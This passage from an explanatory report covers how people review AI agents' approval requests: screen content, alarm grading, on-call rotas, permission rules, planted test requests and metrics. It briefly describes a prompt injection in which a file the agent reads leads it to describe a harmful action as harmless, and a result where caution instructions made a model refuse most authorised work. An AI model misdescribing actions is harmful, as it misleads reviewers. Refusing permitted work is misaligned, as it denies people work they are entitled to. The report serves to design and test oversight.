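People approved fewer unsafe requests when they had more information. The one-statement summary may have reduced these approvals further, but the difference between the last two rows could be chance. When the problem depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests on each screen, so the summary made no difference.

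Suppose 100 of a company's 10,000 requests are unsafe. Going from the first screen to the last would stop about 31 more of the unsafe actions, but reviewers would also refuse roughly 580 more harmless ones and spend about 47 more hours reviewing. The extra refusals and hours are worth accepting when the AI wants to delete live tables, but not when it wants to name files.

What a hurried reviewer should see is less clear. Half of the decisions on the fullest screen took longer than 33 seconds, so a reviewer with 20 seconds would often run out of time. Because the experiment did not limit time, it can't show whether the short description would be better under a deadline. Tatasciore and Loft found that more information about a system's reasoning improved accuracy but did not remove the harm from a short deadline. A sensible compromise is to put the action and its effect at the top, and the reasoning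 behind a link.

The software that will run the command should fill in the action and its effect. If the agent writes this text, hidden instructions in a file it has read could lead it to describe a harmful action as harmless. The software should also ask for approval again if the command changes after the reviewer approves it.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which draws on interviews with software practitioners and a survey, found that people care whether they can undo an action and whether they can work out afterwards what happened. This suggests what people want to know, but it doesn't show that telling them prevents mistakes. Nobody seems to have tested whether stating the time left or what happens without a reply improves decisions either. Both are still worth including, because an owner who knows that the table will be kept if they don't reply has no need to tap "delete" just because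 time is running out. If the table would be deleted without a reply, the owner can press "keep it" first and investigate afterwards.

### Alerts that show how likely the danger is

In 1988, Robert Sorkin and two colleagues proposed *likelihood alarms*, which show how likely a problem is. For example, a yellow light might mean that a problem is possible, and a red light that a problem is almost certain.

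Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, in *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, tested the idea on 44 students who monitored containers in a simulated chemical plant while doing arithmetic. The system raised 68 alarms per 100 containers, and 43% of them were real. Students had five seconds to decide whether to repair a container and could not check it first. They responded to 38 of the 68 alarms when there was only one kind. When the alarms were split into red and yellow, they responded to all 16 red ones but only 12 of the 52 yellow ones.

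The students made fewer needless repairs with the graded alarms, but they did not miss significantly fewer faulty containers. This is because 88% of the red alarms and 29% of the yellow ones were real, so about 14 faults came with a red alarm and 15 with a yellow one. Responding to 12 of the 52 yellow alarms would catch only three or four of those 15.

Ignoring most yellow alarms made sense in the experiment because a missed fault was as bad as a needless repair. For the customer table, a missed deletion is far worse than a check, and a yellow label could lead the owner to skip an alert worth opening. Grades are therefore safer for deciding which requests to open first than which to ignore.

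Other experiments found that graded alarms had no benefit or even did harm. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* found that three alert levels were no better than two. In *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, Zhou (2026) gave 18 students nine seconds to search each image of a bag. When the detector was 90% accurate, the students did worse with graded alarms than with a plain "danger" or "safe", and worse than the detector alone. With only six students at each level of accuracy, the result needs repeating, but it is a reason not to assume that more detail helps.

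American regulators have accepted both single warnings and graded risk levels in software for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. According to the FDA (2026), Bayesian Health's software shows a single flag reading "Sepsis Risk High", while the earlier Sepsis ImmunoScore sorts patients into four risk categories. The clearance doesn't show which design gets a better response from doctors and nurses.

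### Who should be on call

Even a well-written request needs someone available to read it. Software companies use on-call rotas, in which engineers take turns to be available at any hour. Google's *Being On-Call* gives typical response times of 5 minutes for services that users depend on directly and 30 minutes for less urgent ones. The shorter limit follows from the company's targets. A service that must work 99.99% of the time can be down for only 13 minutes in three months, so a single outage would exceed that allowance if the engineer took 15 minutes to respond.

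A five-minute response limit restricts the person on call much more than a 30-minute one. According to Google's *On-Call*, an engineer with a five-minute limit can't travel, must keep a connected laptop within arm's reach, and must coordinate closely with a backup, while an engineer with 30 minutes can run a quick errand. Great Circle's *How often should your engineers be on call* (2018) reports that Google paid 66% of normal wages for five-minute duty outside working hours and 33% for 30-minute duty. Covering all 128 hours of the week outside a 40-hour job would therefore cost about 84 hours' pay with a five-minute limit and 42 with a 30-minute limit, before any cap. A company should check whether its agents need answers within five minutes before paying for that coverage.

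Google also limits on-call duty to a quarter of each engineer's time. A single site therefore needs at least eight people to keep a primary contact and a backup available around the clock (2 ÷ 0.25). Each engineer should handle no more than two incidents in a 12-hour shift, because an incident takes about six hours, including the follow-up.

These limits suit rare emergencies. If agents send 50 approval requests a shift, the company needs people whose job during that shift is to answer them. Google's advice comes from long experience, not from experiments that compared different rotas.

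The system should set separate deadlines for acknowledging a request and for deciding on it. The database owner needs four and a half minutes to read and check, so calling the backup after five minutes without a decision will sometimes interrupt a second person just as the owner is finishing. It would be better to call the backup if the owner asks for help or hasn't acknowledged the request within two minutes.

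Sometimes the request should also go to whoever carries out the next step. The review *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* describes a randomised project with 598 sepsis patients in which the hospital's software flagged likely cases and notified a pharmacist. The median time to antibiotics fell from 3.0 to 2.3 hours. The project tested the flag and the notification together, so it can't show how much the pharmacist contributed.

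### One person or two?

Suppose each of two reviewers has an 80% chance of answering within five minutes, at a random moment in that period, and otherwise doesn't answer at all. If their absences are independent, the results depend on when the system pages the second person:

| Second person paged | Answered within 5 min | Within 7 min | Within 10 min | People paged per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
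| After 5 minutes | 80% | 86% | 96% | 1.2 |
| After 2 minutes | 90% | 96% | 96% | 1.7 |
| At once | 96% | 96% | 96% | 2 |

Paging both people at once halves the time needed to reach a 96% chance of an answer, but it interrupts two people every time. Both people would answer the same request 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8), possibly in different ways, so the software should let the first person claim the request and show the other that it is taken.

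People may also answer less readily if they expect someone else to do it. O'Reilly's *Being on call* gives the rule of thumb that alerting everyone amounts to alerting no one, and recommends alerting everyone only in teams of one or two. Paging both people is still more likely to get an answer within five minutes than paging one, unless this effect cuts each person's chance of answering from 80% to below 55%.

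Shared absences are a bigger problem. Let $s$ be the share of the time when everyone on the list is away together, perhaps in the same team meeting, and let $p$ be each person's chance of answering otherwise. With $n$ people, the share of requests that nobody answers is

$$s + (1 - s)(1 - p)^n$$

If $s$ is 10% and $p$ is 88.9%, each person still answers 80% of requests overall. But two people now leave 11% unanswered instead of 4%, and adding a third from the same meeting only reduces that to 10%. A third person who also answers 80% of requests, but whose absences are unrelated to theirs, would reduce it to about 2%.

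A trial of sepsis alerts in five Saudi hospitals shows how much it could matter whether people miss the same alerts. Each alert went to the patient's nurse and physician, according to NEJM Journal Watch. Critical Care Reviews reports that nurses acknowledged alerts for 73% of the patients who had them, and physicians for 72%. If nurses and physicians responded independently, at least one of them would have acknowledged alerts for about 92% of these patients. If they missed the same patients, the figure would be only 73%. The separate percentages don't show which figure is closer to the truth, so a company should record how often nobody on the list answers.

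Engineers at Google spread servers out so that one broken switch can't disable too many of them. A company can do the same with reviewers by choosing a backup from another team, in another building or time zone. But the people who know most about the customer table are probably in the same meeting. Google's teams usually give new engineers three to nine months before they go on call. A backup from elsewhere may need similar preparation, or at least written instructions for each kind of request. Someone who answers promptly without understanding the table can do worse than the default of keeping it.

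### Deciding before the agent asks

The easiest way to get a decision on time is to make it before the clock starts. The database owner could set rules like these before the agent begins:

| Action | Rule |
|---|---|
| Read a table | Go ahead |
| Delete a temporary table that the agent created | Go ahead |
| Rename a table that nothing has read for 13 months | Go ahead with up to five a day, and report them |
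| Delete any other table | Ask, and keep the table if nobody answers |
| Change a billing table | Never |

Thirteen months is long enough to include a yearly tax report. If the agent would otherwise send 40 requests a day and the first three rules cover 36 of them, the owner has four left to check, which takes 18 minutes a day instead of three hours.

Before a particular absence, the owner can also answer the most likely urgent question in a note, such as "If the disk fills up while I'm in the meeting, move the logs to other storage but delete nothing."

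Rules help only if they decide a case without asking the person, and people in Yan's experiment mostly set theirs to "ask". The categories may have been too broad, since "deleting things" covers both a temporary file and the company's billing records. Better tools might help. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, surveyed 21 proposed systems that let users set their own permissions, compared them with five commercial agents, and found sizeable gaps in usability, transparency and user control.

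An agent with a limit on each action also needs a limit on the total. If it may spend up to $50 without asking, it can make 100 purchases of $49 and spend $4,900 that nobody approved.

Enforcing the rules in the software that runs the agent's tools is safer than relying on written instructions. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Designing for Doubt*, tested both on 144 simulated tasks in personnel and server management. Instructions to be careful, used alone, raised the share of hazardous actions GPT-4o avoided from 53% to 83%, but cut the share of authorised actions it completed from 79% to 4%. With checks in the software, the figures were 90% and 92%.

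Across seven models, the checks stopped 87.5% to 91% of hazardous actions and let through 75% to 92% of authorised ones. Instructions alone did much less damage with some of the other models. All seven models are now old. The test also included only 24 authorised tasks, so each one changes the result by four percentage points.

A new rule that makes an agent ask for approval should have a trial period. Google recommends running a new alert for about a week without paging anyone, to see how often it would have gone off. A company could do the same with approval requests. If a rule would produce 200 a day, the company would find out before reviewers had to handle them.

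### Planted tests and drills

Airports already test screeners with fake threats. Software called *threat image projection* inserts pictures of guns, knives or bombs into X-ray images of real bags, records whether the screener reports them, and then reveals that they were tests.

Planted approval requests must be harmless even if someone approves them, as Anthropic's were. They should also look like the agent's ordinary requests. If every test involves a table called "test_danger", reviewers will learn to spot the tests, and the catch rate will rise without any improvement in safety. Even with realistic tests, the rate may overstate how well reviewers catch real dangers, because people find dangers more easily when they see them more often.

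Measuring a reviewer's catch rate precisely takes many tests. Someone who refuses 18 of 20 planted requests has a catch rate of 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 70% to 97%. With 180 out of 200, it narrows to about 85% to 93%. At one test a week, collecting 200 results from one person would take almost four years. Most companies will have to combine results from several reviewers, so they will learn how well the arrangement works but little about any individual.

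The catch rate is also not enough on its own, because a reviewer who refuses everything catches every planted danger. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian recommend reporting both the share of hazardous actions stopped and the share of safe actions that go ahead.

Besides planting requests to test people's decisions, an organisation can run drills to test whether a request reaches anyone who can decide. Google's engineers role-play incidents (an exercise called Wheel of Misfortune), and the company runs several days of disaster tests once a year. It also wants every engineer to be on call at least once or twice a quarter, because people lose touch with a system they rarely have to deal with. A useful drill for the database agent would be to send a request at lunchtime with the owner's phone switched off and time how long the backup takes to respond. The drill should include the usual competing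 messages, which Boeing's simulator tests left out.

### Which figures to track

Alerts from TREWS (Targeted Real-time Early Warning System), sepsis software at five American hospitals, show why average response time is a poor measure. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports 31,591 alerts over two years. Clinicians entered an evaluation for 53% of them within an hour, 73% within three hours and 89% eventually.

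The median response was therefore under an hour, but there is no 90th percentile, because clinicians never evaluated 11% of the alerts. Leaving those out would raise the share evaluated within three hours from 73% to 82% (73 ÷ 89) and make the system look more dependable than it was. A company should count unanswered requests as slower than every answered one, and report the share that miss the time budget separately for nights, weekends and each team.

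*From perception to response*, a review of wearable monitors in hospitals, calls for studies to report acknowledgement, bedside assessment and the resulting treatment. The equivalent for an AI agent would be to log when the reviewer opened the request, whether they looked at the evidence, and what they decided.

Companies also need to be careful how they count planted requests that nobody answers. An approval gate would have blocked the dangerous action, so the arrangement worked even though the reviewer failed to respond. But under a veto window the action would have gone ahead, so the test counts as a miss. A company that leaves unanswered tests out of its catch rate could therefore make a dangerous veto window look safe.

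### Did faster answers save lives?

The best-known evidence that prompt responses to an AI system's alerts improve outcomes also comes from TREWS. In a 2022 study, Adams and colleagues examined 6,877 sepsis patients whom the software had flagged before they received antibiotics. When a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours, the patient's risk of dying in hospital was 3.3 percentage points lower, after adjusting for how ill patients were and how they presented.

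This was an observational study, so faster confirmation may not have caused the difference. Clinicians probably confirmed the obvious cases fastest, and patients with unusual symptoms may have been harder to treat as well as to recognise. Well-staffed wards could have had both quicker responses and better care. The researchers could adjust only for differences that appeared in the records.

The comparison also mixes late answers with wrong ones. All of these patients had sepsis, so the group without a prompt confirmation could include patients whose alerts a clinician had promptly but wrongly dismissed, and a faster page would not have helped them.

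The Saudi trial gives stronger evidence about whether to show alerts, because they were switched on ward by ward in random order. Across 60,055 admissions, 3.2% of patients died in hospital with visible alerts and 3.1% without them. After adjustment for changes over time and differences between wards, the risk of death was 15% lower with the alerts. That result depends heavily on the adjustment, since the trial ran during the COVID-19 pandemic and the mix of patients changed. Emergency resuscitation calls and a serious type of bowel infection were more common with the alerts.

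Neither study randomised how quickly people responded. A hospital could call a backup after 15 minutes for a randomly chosen half of its unacknowledged alerts and after an hour for the rest, then compare how the patients fared. Companies that run AI agents could do the same experiment more easily, using planted requests that put nobody at risk.
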